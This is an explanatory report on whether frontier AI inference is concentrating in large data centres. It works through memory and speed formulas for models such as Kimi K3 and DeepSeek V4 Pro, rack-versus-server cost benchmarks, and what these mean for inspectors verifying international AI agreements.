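# Is frontier AI inference moving into large data centres or spreading out?

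## What the question means and the terms needed to answer it

Inference is running a trained AI model to produce output, such as a chat reply or a change to a computer program. Training comes first and sets the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Training a leading model takes thousands of closely linked, specialized chips running for weeks or months. Running the model takes far fewer chips, and anyone with a copy of the weights can do it wherever there is a large enough machine. The size of the machine needed affects who can use the most capable ("frontier") models, what users pay, and who can oversee the models.

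Suppose several governments agree to forbid a dangerous use of AI, such as help with designing a biological weapon. Their inspectors would then need to know every place where a capable enough model could run. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) say that checking a rule about inference requires inspectors to know of every running copy of the model and to ensure that each has the agreed oversight applied. They thought that controls on chips might work, with great difficulty, for a model that needs more than 64 cutting-edge AI chips. If the model runs on consumer hardware, they judged it likely infeasible to bring all the machines under control.

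Existing rules give inspectors little to start from. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that the thresholds in force apply to training. The EU AI Act presumes systemic risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations but sets no threshold for inference. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would ban keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of an Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, and 16 of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft treaty also targets training, but Scher and colleagues concede that once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe through inference, controls would have to cover inference too and would be more invasive.

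Inference is also harder to monitor than training because it spreads between sites much more easily. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, expected that governments would learn less from tracking the largest data centres if more capability came from inference. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) write in *How to Catch a GPU* that as the computing power needed for a violation shrinks, finding hidden facilities is the first task to become intractable. Their analysis excludes consumer graphics chips.

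### Three questions that sound like one

People who ask whether inference is centralizing may want to know where providers serve most tokens (the word fragments that language models process), where a given model is cheapest to run, or where it can run at all. These questions can have different answers, even for the same model at the same time.

Meta released Muse Spark Open, a model with 816 billion parameters, in October 2026. Several companies, including Together AI and Groq, sell access to it from their own servers, and Meta says a pair of Apple desktop computers can also run it, as Asianet Newsable's *Apple And Meta Collaborate To Run Muse Models On Mac* reports. The model can therefore run in an office, but it is very probably cheapest at a provider with many customers, because they share the hardware. There is no public count of where most of its tokens are produced, but the host of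 a podcast by Latitude Media, an energy news outlet, put the share of all AI computing that happens in large data centres at "effectively 100%". That is a loose figure from a conversation and is not reliable to within a few per cent.

A company planning its budget needs the answer about cost, and an electricity planner needs the one about volume. The inspector needs to know every place the model can run. If she looked only at volume, she would watch the large data centre campuses and overlook the office.

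"Spreading out" is ambiguous in much the same way. Ben Lee, a computer engineer at the University of Pennsylvania and the guest on that podcast, guessed that 80% of inference computing could leave the largest sites within ten years. He thought most of it would go to "edge" data centres, which are smaller and nearer the users, and perhaps 1% to consumer devices. That would be a very large change for the power grid but a smaller one for an inspector, since a 20-megawatt building full of AI chips is still a data centre.

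### One request, step by step

The cheapest place to run a model can differ from the smallest place that can run it because of how models produce text. Mixtral 8×7B, which the French company Mistral released in December 2023, is small enough to keep the arithmetic easy. Suppose a user gives it a contract of about 4,000 tokens and asks for a summary.

A model's weights must be in the machine's memory before it can process any text. Mixtral has 46.7 billion parameters, or individual weights. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) puts their size at 93.4 GB, with the usual two bytes each. The text then passes through a stack of layers. In a dense model, the older kind, every parameter is used for every token. Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model. Each of its layers contains eight separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small component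 called the router picks two of them for each token, so only 12.9 billion parameters are active for any one token. This saves computation but not memory, because the next token may go to other experts and all of them must stay loaded. The memory a machine needs therefore depends on total parameters, while the computation for each token depends on active parameters.

The first stage of the request is prefill, in which the model processes the whole contract in parallel. Each weight that the chip fetches from memory is used for many tokens at once, so computing speed limits how fast prefill runs. Prefill also builds the KV (key-value) cache, a stored record of the tokens so far, so the model doesn't have to reprocess them at every later step. For this contract the cache takes up about half a gigabyte. It grows in proportion to the text's length, and at 128,000 tokens, which is more than Mixtral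 is designed to handle, it would take up 17.2 GB.

The machine then writes the summary one token at a time, a stage called decode. It cannot parallelize this stage for a single user because each new token depends on the one before. For every token, it reads the active weights (about 25.8 GB) and the KV cache but does only a modest amount of arithmetic, so memory speed limits how fast it can write. A machine that reads 1,000 GB per second could write at most 38 tokens per second for this user, however fast its processors.

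That leaves most of the computing power idle. The usual remedy is batching, which means processing many requests together so that they share one reading of the weights. *FlashAccel* (2026), a chip-design paper, notes that all requests use the same weights but each has its own KV cache. With 64 users in the batch, the router will send at least one token to practically every expert, so the machine has to read all 93.4 GB of weights and 64 caches at each step. The table shows the calculation, using Patel and Singh's figures.

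| | One request | 64 requests together |
|---|---|---|
| Memory needed | 94 GB | 128 GB |
| Data read per step | 26 GB | 128 GB |
| Data read per token written | 26 GB | 2 GB |
| Most tokens per second, all users (at 1,000 GB per second) | 38 | 501 |
| Most tokens per second, each user | 38 | 8 |

The operator gets about thirteen times the output for about a third more memory, though each user waits longer. These figures are upper limits that ignore computing time and traffic between chips, but handling more requests together certainly raises output. According to *InfiniLoRA* (2026), a paper on serving software, one request is enough to keep a chip busy during prefill, but decode needs tens to hundreds of simultaneous requests to make full use of the memory's speed. Small machines often lack the memory for that many. *FlashAccel* reports that a single H100 holding all of Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized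 open model, can handle fewer than eight requests at a time.

Prefill strains the processors and decode strains the memory, so operators increasingly run them on separate machines, which is called disaggregated serving. Separating them also keeps one user's long prompt from delaying everyone else's output, a problem that *Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space* (2026) describes. Disaggregated serving can also work outside data centres. Tom's Hardware's *Two Nvidia DGX Spark systems fused with M3 Ultra Mac Studio* reports a demonstration in which desktop machines divided the two stages and ran a small model 2.8 times as fast as one of the machines alone.

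### Minimum and efficient hardware

Minimum hardware is the smallest machine on which a model runs at a usable speed. Efficient hardware is the machine on which its cost per token is lowest. For Mixtral in the example above, minimum hardware needs about 94 GB of memory. Efficient hardware needs enough memory for many caches and, just as important, enough requests to fill the batch. A person asking one question at a time cannot fill the batch on any machine, but someone running a hundred automated agents in parallel might.

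Ma and Patterson (2026) observe in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that memory capacity determines the minimum hardware needed to run a model. How much memory a model needs depends on how many bits each weight takes up, and storing weights with fewer bits is called quantization. Muse Glimmer, a small open model from Meta, runs on one H100 at full precision. LMSYS's *SGLang Adds Day-0 Support for Muse Glimmer* (2026) also describes a four-bit version of 18 GB that fits on an RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers. Whether a quantized model still works well enough has to be tested for each task.

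Experts differ on how much of a disadvantage a small site has. Lee told Latitude Media that he knew of no great technical penalty, since one GPU, or perhaps eight in a single machine, probably handles any given prompt. Ma and Patterson of Google stress that large weights now require systems of several chips, and that MoE designs and long contexts make those systems bigger. Both views can be right, because Lee was describing the hardware that one prompt occupies. We can infer little from that about the operator's cost per token when the batch is nearly empty.

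Scher and Thiergart saw that both home computers and data-centre chips matter to an agreement. If a home computer can run a model, but far more slowly than data-centre chips, restrictions on those chips might still be effective against misuse that needs a lot of output quickly, though not against misuse that needs only one good answer within a week.

### Why "recentralizing"

A move into large data centres would be a return for AI inference. When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in June 2020, outsiders could use it only through the company's own service, and this remained the normal way to use a leading model until the end of 2022. After Meta released LLaMA in February 2023, open-weight models, which Fortune (2026) defines as ones that anyone can download and run on their own equipment, became a hobby as well as a business. The smallest version of LLaMA's successor took up 13.4 GB, small enough for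 a good home computer, and many people ran such models at home in 2023 and 2024.

The best open models then became too large for home computers. DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, appeared in January 2025. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) reports that R1's underlying model has 671 billion total parameters, of which 37 billion are active. The total is about fourteen times Mixtral's. Anyone could download R1, but hardly anyone owned a machine with enough memory to hold it. By October 2026 desktop machines had partly caught up. Muse Spark Open needs about a terabyte of memory, which four Mac Studios supply for roughly $38,000, according to Engadget's *Meta built a huge open-weight AI model for Macs* (2026).

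So "recentralizing" describes where the best open models could run, though that movement has begun to reverse. It probably doesn't describe where most tokens come from, because most seem to have always been generated in large data centres.

### The order of the judgement

Where a model can serve a given use depends first on its size, because the total number of parameters and the bits used to store each one determine how much memory must be available before the model can run. The second factor is the cost of small scale, meaning how much more a token costs on a desktop or a single server than on a large installation with a full batch. The third is context, since a use that keeps a whole code base in view may need far more memory than the weights alone.

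Compression can undo much of this, either through quantization or through distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Both methods may lose some of the ability that made the model worth running. Once the size of the compressed model is known, the next step is to look at what local hardware, such as desktops and small clusters, achieves in tests.

Figures on actual use come after that. They show where tokens come from now, which is easy to mistake for a limit on where they could come from. Delay is next, because a capability that needs a large facility today may need much less in a few years, and an agreement has to outlast a generation of chips. The dangerous use comes last because it determines how much the rest matters. A patient user who wants a few thousand tokens can make do with the minimum hardware, while an operation that needs millions of tokens an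 hour will want hardware much closer to the efficient kind.

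## Calculating the smallest hardware that can run a model

Two short formulas give a first estimate of the hardware a model needs. One gives the memory the weights take up, and the other gives the highest speed at which a machine can generate text for one user. Developers of open-weight models publish the numbers these formulas use, but outsiders have to guess them for closed models.

### The memory and speed formulas

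The memory formula is:

*weight memory in bytes = total parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8*

A model with 27 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each takes up 13.5 GB. At 4 bits, every trillion parameters take up 500 GB, or half a terabyte (TB).

The speed formula is:

*most tokens per second for one user = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active weights read per token*

Memory bandwidth is how much data the processors can fetch from memory each second. This formula gave the limit of 38 tokens per second for Mixtral.

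Two large open models show how much the formulas differ for an MoE model. DeepSeek's V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion total parameters, of which 49 billion are active, according to the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion, of which 104 billion are active, according to *Kimi K3*, a page from SemiAnalysis, a firm that measures AI hardware. The table applies both formulas to these models and, for comparison, to a hypothetical dense model the size of K3, assuming 4 bits per weight and a machine that reads 1,000 GB per second.

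| Model | Weight memory | Read per token | Most tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 13.5 GB | 74 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 GB | 24.5 GB | 41 |
| Kimi K3 | 1,400 GB | 52 GB | 19 |
| Dense, 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 1,400 GB | 0.7 |

K3 needs about a hundred times as much memory as the 27-billion-parameter model but reads only about four times as much per token, which favours machines with a lot of slow memory. If the machine in the table had 2 TB of memory at the same speed, a dense model of K3's size would generate less than one token per second, while K3 might generate text as fast as a person reads. Fast memory costs more than slow memory, so sparse models have made large total sizes less of an obstacle for a patient user with a modest budget.

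The speed formula gives the maximum speed when each reading of the weights produces one token, and real machines usually fall well short of it. Speculative decoding can exceed this limit by producing several tokens per reading. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single reading. A user's summary on Moonshot AI's download page for K3 cites tests in which this method raised the speed for each user from 118 to 370 tokens per second on Nvidia's GB300 chips.

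### Four models against four machines

Nvidia's B300 chip has 288 GB of memory, according to a guide to running DeepSeek's models from vLLM (2026), an open-source serving software project. A server with eight of these chips has about 2.3 TB, and an NVL72 rack with 72 of them has about 21 TB. The older B200 nominally has 192 GB, so a server has about 1.5 TB and a rack about 14 TB. The gaming card in the next table has 32 GB, the most that Nvidia offers on a card for home computers. The last model in the table is a hypothetical closed model with 10 trillion parameters. Each cell gives the number of machines needed to hold only the model's weights, at 4 bits each.

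| Model | Gaming cards (32 GB) | B200 servers (1.5 TB) | B300 servers (2.3 TB) | NVL72 racks (14 or 21 TB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 27 billion (13.5 GB) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (0.8 TB) | 25 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 (1.4 TB) | 44 | 1 by the formula, 2 in practice | 1 | 1 |
| Assumed closed model (5 TB) | 157 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The best open models therefore need a server, but not a full rack. An eight-chip server is at most about the size of a small refrigerator, and many universities and mid-sized companies have one. The gaming-card column is mainly for scale. Linking 44 gaming cards to run K3 would be impractical, because sending data between them would make the model extremely slow.

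The B200 entry for K3 shows that the memory formula can underestimate the hardware a model needs. By the formula, K3 just fits on one B200 server, but Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026), a guide from a company that rents out chips, gives the size of the published files as 1.56 TB, which exceeds the server's memory by about 25 GB. According to Runpod, another rental company, Moonshot stored only K3's routed experts (those that the router chooses among) at 4 bits and kept most of the rest at 16. Each small group of 4-bit weights also needs a scaling factor, which takes up space. The average comes to about 4.49 bits per parameter.

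The preview version of DeepSeek V4 Pro is similarly larger than the formula predicts. Its files total 865 GB, according to the news site 4o4 AI, while the formula gives 800 GB. In August 2026, DeepSeek replaced the preview with a version that NVIDIA (2026) lists at 1.65 trillion parameters, which adds a little more. For a model published at "4 bits", it seems sensible to add about a tenth to the formula's answer, and to look up the actual file size if the result is close to a machine's limit.

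The mixture of precisions has a larger effect on speed, because the model uses the parts of K3 that Moonshot kept at 16 bits for every token. The layer sizes that SemiAnalysis lists imply that about 49 billion of the 104 billion active parameters belong to routed experts. The other 55 billion are mostly at 16 bits. For each token, the machine has to read about 26 GB for the experts and about 111 GB for the rest, a total of 137 GB instead of the 52 GB in the first table. This lowers the maximum speed of the 1,000 GB-per-second machine from 19 tokens per second to about 7.

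V4 Pro loses less. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro* describes experts stored at 4 bits and most other weights at 8 bits. The same calculation then gives about 38 GB per token and a ceiling of 26 tokens per second. On a slow machine, the speed gap between the two models is therefore wider than their total sizes suggest.

### How large are the closed models?

The 10-trillion-parameter model in the table is an assumption, because the leading closed developers do not disclose parameter counts. Outsiders have tried hardest to estimate the size of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic at first offered only to a few partners because of its skill at finding security flaws. No developer has confirmed the estimates below.

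In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, estimated the size of Mythos from rumours and prices. He started with estimates of 3 to 5 trillion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the leading models at the time. Mythos cost five times as much per token as Opus, which could be due to a larger model, longer reasoning or servers that Anthropic expected to be partly idle. Lambert guessed that the price reflected a mix of these and supposed that Mythos had about twice as many parameters, or 6 to 10 trillion. He warned readers not to take the figures as ground truth.

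Other outsiders start from the computing power Anthropic could have used for training. The equivalent of 200,000 H100s, running for three months at 40% utilisation, would perform roughly 10²⁷ operations. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, and one rule of thumb for making the best use of the computation is to train on 120 tokens per active parameter. These figures imply about 1.2 trillion active parameters. If the total is four to eight times the active count, the model has 5 to 10 trillion parameters. People who reason this way tend to favour the upper end for Mythos, partly because Google's newest AI chips, which Anthropic rents, would run a model of that size efficiently.

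The least certain part of this estimate is the ratio of total to active parameters. K3 has 27 times as many total parameters as active ones, and V4 Pro has 33 times as many. Using K3's ratio would put Mythos at about 32 trillion total parameters. Anthropic may also have chosen a smaller model and trained it on more text than the rule of thumb suggests. So the agreement between this estimate and Lambert's is weaker evidence than it looks.

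A third approach estimates a model's size from how many obscure facts it knows, without using prices or chip counts. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asked models 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity, such as the research field of a little-cited computer scientist. A model cannot deduce such facts, so it has to store them, and previous work suggests that each parameter can hold about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge. Li fitted a line to the scores of 93 open-weight models of known size, found that scores rose by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters, and used the line to estimate the sizes of closed models from their scores. For MoE models, total parameters predicted scores better than active parameters did, as expected if the facts are spread across all the experts.

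| Closed model | Li's central estimate | Li's 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5 trillion | 1.1 to 11.2 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.6 trillion | 0.5 to 5.1 trillion |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.1 trillion | 0.3 to 3.4 trillion |

Li's central estimates for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 are well below the 3 to 5 trillion parameters that Lambert started from, although the ranges overlap. If Li's estimates are more accurate and Mythos is about twice the size of Opus, Mythos has only about 3 trillion parameters.

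Li had only two open models above a trillion parameters to anchor the line, so his largest estimates are extrapolations. His method also underestimates the size of models that decline to answer when unsure. Claude Opus 4.8 is estimated at 236 billion parameters, far below Opus 4.6, and Li attributes this to more frequent refusals rather than a smaller model. He treats the estimates for such models as lower bounds.

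### If the estimate is wrong by a factor of three

Li's ranges extend by a factor of about 3.2 in each direction, so a factor of three either way is a reasonable error to test for the assumed size of 10 trillion parameters. Anthropic has not said how many bits it uses per weight, so the next table gives the number of eight-chip B300 servers needed at both 4 and 8 bits.

| Total parameters | Weights at 4 bits | Servers | Weights at 8 bits | Servers |
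|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 trillion | 1.7 TB | 1 | 3.3 TB | 2 |
| 10 trillion | 5 TB | 3 | 10 TB | 5 |
| 30 trillion | 15 TB | 7 | 30 TB | 14 |

At the low end of the size estimates, a closed frontier model needs the same single server as K3. At the high end, stored at 4 bits, it is too big for a B200 rack but fits in a B300 rack. This uncertainty matters a good deal to an inspector, who might be looking for either one machine in an office or a rack with its own cooling. Even the smallest version would need more than fifty gaming cards, so the owner of one card could not run it.

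The 4-bit column is probably the better guide to minimum hardware, whatever precision Anthropic uses in its own data centres, because someone who obtained the weights could quantize them with some loss of quality. Going below 4 bits would shrink the model further.

Lambert also suggested that running a model of this kind with 8 trillion parameters would take on the order of 100 H100s, cost about $10,000 a day, and might be very slow. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so 100 of them have 8 TB. The weights would fill all of that memory at 8 bits per parameter, or half of it at 4 bits.

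His price works out at about $4 per chip per hour. Lambert used it to argue that far fewer people could run such a model than could download it, which seems right for individuals. But an ordinary company could afford $10,000 a day, and so could a criminal group that expects to earn more than that from what the model finds.

### Common errors

The most common mistake is to calculate memory from active parameters. A machine running V4 Pro must hold all 1.6 trillion parameters, which need about 33 times as much memory as the 49 billion active ones. The active parameters alone would take up 24.5 GB at 4 bits, which seems to fit on a gaming card. Another mistake is to account for 4-bit compression twice. K3's 1.56 TB download is already the 4-bit version, and Runpod notes that Moonshot has published no 16-bit one. People see a large download, assume it holds 16-bit weights, and divide by four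 to get the size of a 4-bit version.

Another mistake is to forget the KV cache, which shares memory with the weights. A user who ran K3 on sixteen H200 chips, each with 141 GB, posted the results on Moonshot AI's download page. The weights took about 103 GB on each chip. After other overheads, about 8 GB per chip remained for the cache, enough for 308,608 tokens shared among all users. K3 accepts a context of about a million tokens, so this installation could not serve even one full-length request.

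K3 is also a lenient case because most of its layers keep a fixed-size record instead of a growing cache (vLLM, *Kimi K3 Is Here*, 2026).

The same user's first attempt used different serving software, which had a fault that made the weights take up 130 GB per chip. The weights loaded but left room for a context of only about 22,000 tokens, which the user called unusable.

That illustrates the last error, which is to assume that a model is usable because it loads. Even the successful installation produced only 16.8 tokens per second for a single user. An H200 can read well over 1,000 GB per second, so at the corrected figure of 137 GB per token, sixteen of them should have a ceiling above 100 tokens per second. The user attributed the shortfall to the H200's lack of circuits for K3's 4-bit format, which forces the chip to convert the weights while running the model. Traffic between the two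 servers probably slowed it further. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists an output speed of 32.9 tokens per second for K3 as a paid service. The sixteen chips ran at about half that speed, which is tolerable for one person. But with 54 requests at once, half of the requests took a minute or more to produce a short answer.

Whether a speed is usable depends on the task. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* compares machines at a demanding target of 200 tokens per second per user. With a prompt of 8,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000, V4 Pro reaches the target on both B200 and B300 chips. In a test that imitates an automated agent, with a long context and many turns, none of the machines with results reaches the target for V4 Pro or K3, even though all the Nvidia machines in that comparison can load V4 Pro.

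The published advice for K3 reflects these standards. vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a guide to running the model, requires at least eight GB300 chips and recommends several servers for production traffic. NVIDIA publishes ready-made configurations with 16 GB200s, 16 GB300s or 32 H200s. Moonshot itself recommends 64 or more chips. Eight chips are enough for a small group of users who can accept limits on context and speed. Moonshot's figure is for a company that wants to serve many customers cheaply.

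## Measuring how much cheaper a rack is than a small server

Eight chips can hold Kimi K3, but Moonshot recommends 64 or more because a larger installation produces cheaper tokens. The saving depends mostly on how many requests arrive at once and how fast each user wants the answer. In some tests, a single server was cheaper than a rack for very fast service.

### Why MoE models reward scale

An MoE model needs a much larger batch than a dense model before batching pays off fully, because the router divides the batch among the experts. DeepSeek-R1 has 256 routed experts in each MoE layer and uses eight of them per token. A batch of 64 requests puts 64 tokens through every weight in a dense model, but only 64 × 8 ÷ 256 = 2 tokens through the average expert in R1. Raising that average to 64 takes a batch of 2,048. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) found that about 32 requests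 are enough to activate 50 to 60% of the experts in a layer. The chips then read more than half of the model at each step and use each expert they read for only about two tokens on average.

A batch of that size needs room for 2,048 KV caches, and on a small machine the experts take up much of the memory. Operators can free some of it by spreading the experts over more chips, which is called wide expert parallelism. Suppose an operator stores R1 at 8 bits per weight, with about 640 billion parameters in routed experts and the other 30 billion copied onto every chip. In a group of eight B200 chips, each chip holds 80 GB of experts and 30 GB of other weights, which leaves 82 GB of its 192 GB for caches. In a group of 64, each chip holds only 10 GB of experts and has 152 GB left. At 4 bits per weight, moving from eight chips to 64 gains much less, from 137 GB to 172 GB, so quantization gives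 a small installation some of the cache space that a large one gets from its size.

The wider group also sends more tokens to each expert. If every chip handles 64 requests, eight chips send 512 tokens through each layer at every step, or 16 per expert. Sixty-four chips send 4,096, or 128 per expert. Each chip in the wider group reads an eighth as many expert weights and uses each weight it reads for eight times as many tokens. If the 64 chips were split into eight groups, each running its own copy of the model, every group would have to read all the experts for its own batch of 512 tokens.

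The disadvantage is the traffic between chips. A token's experts are usually on other chips, so each MoE layer needs one exchange to send tokens to their experts and another to bring back the results. R1 needs about 120 exchanges per step. In an NVL72 rack, each chip can send 900 GB per second to any of the others, according to SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B*. A B200 server has the same links among its own eight chips, but between servers in that test each chip could send only 50 GB per second. When the links are fast, a chip can work on the tokens that have arrived while the rest are on their way, so the exchange adds little time. The links between servers are 18 times slower, so the exchange takes longer than the work and the chips have to wait.

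Wide parallelism can even be counterproductive with only a few requests. Four requests activate at most 32 of R1's 256 experts in a layer, and a chip whose experts receive no tokens sits idle. Patel and colleagues report that with 16 requests or fewer on one server, splitting every expert into eight slices, one per chip, works better. All the chips then share the work equally, but they must exchange data more often.

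### Splitting prefill from decode

Disaggregated serving gives operators another reason to use more than one server. DistServe and Splitwise, two research systems from 2024, ran prefill and decode on separate groups of machines, as *FastAFD* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes. This keeps new prompts from delaying other users and lets the operator choose the number of chips and the batch size for each stage.

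The best division between prefill and decode depends on the work. For prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000, Patel and colleagues describe cheap, slow set-ups with four prefill groups for each decode group, or seven prefill groups for every two decode groups. Fast set-ups have one prefill group for every three or four decode groups. An operator with one eight-chip server has little room to adjust this ratio.

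After prefill, the prefill machine has to send the KV cache to the decode machine. For R1 and a prompt of 8,192 tokens, the cache is roughly 500 MB, which a 50 GB-per-second link could carry in about a hundredth of a second. So splitting prefill and decode across machines works over ordinary data-centre networks and doesn't need a rack.

Patel and colleagues say that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek all combine disaggregated serving with wide expert parallelism in production, and that companies selling access to open models, such as Together AI and Fireworks, do too. For the closed companies, this claim relies on the word of industry analysts, but it fits the economics.

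### DeepSeek-R1 on a rack and on ordinary servers

SemiAnalysis repeats its public benchmark, InferenceX, as chips and software change. In May 2026 it compared a GB200 NVL72 rack with B200 servers, which use the same processor design but have fast links among only eight chips. Both systems ran R1 at 4 bits with prompts and answers of about 1,000 tokens each. They split prefill from decode and used multi-token prediction, a form of speculative decoding in which the model drafts its own next tokens.

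SemiAnalysis put the full cost of owning and running the hardware at $2.21 per GPU-hour for the rack and $1.95 for the servers. The cost per token follows from

*cost per million tokens = cost per GPU-hour × 1,000,000 ÷ (3,600 × tokens per second per GPU)*

where the tokens include both prompts and answers. At 125 tokens per second for each user, the rack processed 4,130 tokens per second per GPU and the servers 941, a ratio of 4.4. The formula gives $0.149 per million tokens for the rack and $0.576 for the servers, so the rack was 3.9 times cheaper. At other speeds the advantage was smaller.

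| Tokens per second per user | Rack, cost per million tokens | B200 servers, cost per million tokens | Servers' cost ÷ rack's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | $0.044 | $0.044 | 1.01 |
| 75 | $0.066 | $0.078 | 1.19 |
| 100 | $0.091 | $0.178 | 1.96 |
| 125 | $0.149 | $0.576 | 3.87 |
| 150 | $0.319 | $0.929 | 2.91 |
| 175 | $0.743 | $1.264 | 1.70 |
| 200 | $1.42 | $1.63 | 1.15 |
| 225 | $2.35 | $2.25 | 0.96 |
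| 250 | $3.30 | $2.81 | 0.85 |

The rack's links make a large difference only between about 75 and 200 tokens per second per user. At lower speeds, thousands of users can share the machines, so even a small group of chips has plenty of tokens for each expert. The rack's cheapest run, at 18 tokens per second per user, spread the experts over only four chips. At very high speeds, there are too few requests for spreading the experts over many chips to help.

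Many customers buy slower service than that. When Patel and colleagues looked at companies selling R1 in February 2026, the typical one delivered about 35 tokens per second per user. In the May test, the rack was only 1 or 2% cheaper at that speed. Faster service is available, but it is expensive. For example, Anthropic charged 6 to 12 times as much for a "fast mode" that ran Claude Opus 4.6 about 2.5 times as fast.

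The factor of 3.9 also looks less certain than the table suggests. SemiAnalysis lists rack runs at 91 and 164 tokens per second per user but none in between, so the value at 125 appears to be interpolated across a range in which throughput falls from 7,698 to 1,149 tokens per second per GPU. At those two listed speeds, the rack was about 1.6 and 2.1 times cheaper than the servers. The rack's cost advantage may well peak between them, but the peak could be anywhere from about two to four times.

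The test also provides little evidence about a small server, because SemiAnalysis compared two pools of chips that were similar in size but had different links. Most of the B200 runs used 44 chips, four for prefill and 40 for decode. The decode chips held five copies of the model, one on each group of eight. The rack runs used between 24 and 44 of the rack's 72 chips.

SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on Kimi K2.5* compares the rack with a small machine, a single B200 server, on a trillion-parameter predecessor of K3. At best, the rack reached 12,587 tokens per second per GPU and the server 4,021. The rack's throughput per GPU was therefore 3.1 times the server's, which makes the server about 2.8 times as expensive per token at the hourly prices above. The rack's best result used a decode group of only eight chips, so links to dozens of other chips can't explain the gap. Separate prefill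 machines probably account for much of it.

The number of simultaneous requests had a much larger effect than the type of machine. The next table shows six runs from the R1 test.

| Machine | Requests at once | Tokens per second per user | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rack | 4 | 286 | $10.12 |
| Rack | 48 | 207 | $1.69 |
| Rack | 2,253 | 91 | $0.08 |
| B200 servers | 6 | 309 | $10.99 |
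| B200 servers | 45 | 191 | $1.46 |
| B200 servers | 1,214 | 74 | $0.08 |

With fewer than fifty requests, both machines cost about twenty times as much per token as they did with a thousand or more. These figures overstate the extra cost for a small operator, who would not spread four requests over 36 chips. But they show why a company that buys the most efficient rack on the market can still pay far more per token than a provider with many customers.

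Software matters too. In February, turning on multi-token prediction cut the cost of running R1 on a GB300 rack at 150 tokens per second from about $2.35 per million tokens to $0.11, according to Patel and colleagues. Anyone running the model can use that method. In the same article, each GPU in a GB200 rack produced nearly three times as many tokens as a B200 at 60 tokens per second but had almost no advantage at 130, which is close to the opposite of the May result. Differences in precision or prompt length may explain some of the change, but software engineers were also improving both systems month by month.

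### When one server is cheaper

SemiAnalysis's cost overview ranked the machines differently for DeepSeek V4 Pro, with a B300 server cheaper than either rack at 200 tokens per second per user. At July 2026 prices, with prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, the B300 server cost $1.41 per million tokens. A GB300 NVL72 rack cost $2.10, about the same as B200 servers, and the older GB200 rack cost $5.92.

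SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T — B300 vs GB300 NVL72 Performance per Dollar* gives more detailed results for the August version of the model, including the approximate number of requests each machine was handling.

| Tokens per second per user | B300 server | Requests on the server | GB300 rack | Requests on the rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | $0.256 | 23 | $0.067 | 1,113 |
| 129 | $0.506 | 5 | $0.183 | 291 |
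| 187 | $1.159 | 1 | $1.279 | 13 |

The rack was 3.8 times cheaper than the server at 71 tokens per second and 2.8 times cheaper at 129. The server became cheaper at around 180, when it was handling about one request at a time. V4 Pro fits in a single B300 server, so no traffic has to leave the machine. Patel and colleagues explain that batches this small don't fill even the slower network between servers. The delay of each step then limits the speed, and the rack's extra bandwidth goes unused.

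The overview's target of 200 tokens per second is therefore just past the point where the rack stops being cheaper. For R1, that point was similar, between 200 and 225. For Kimi K2.5 and its close relatives, SemiAnalysis found the rack 2.2 times cheaper at 64 tokens per second but B200 servers 11% cheaper at 103, so a comparison at only one speed could mislead a buyer.

The GB200 rack's poor result may be partly due to its smaller memory. The GB300's larger memory allows an arrangement of V4 Pro that doesn't fit on the older rack, and SemiAnalysis credits this with 2.3 times as many tokens per dollar at middle speeds. The GB200's links can't be the cause, because they are as fast as those in the GB300 rack.

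Another comparison suggests that most of the factor of 3.8 at 71 tokens per second comes from pooling rather than from the rack's links. In SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T — B200 vs GB300 NVL72 Performance per Dollar*, B200 servers cost $0.073 per million tokens at 66 tokens per second, and the rack cost $0.065. The B300 is a newer chip than the B200 and has more memory, yet the B300 server cost about three and a half times as much per token as the B200 servers at a similar speed. The B200 system was handling about 935 requests and the B300 server 23, so the B200 result almost certainly came from several servers working together.

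Pooled ordinary servers came within about 12% of the rack's cost at 66 tokens per second. The pool cost 1.9 times as much as the rack at 120 tokens per second and 1.1 times as much at 173. The rack's links are valuable at middle speeds, but anyone with several servers, an ordinary fast network and enough customers can get much of the saving over a single server.

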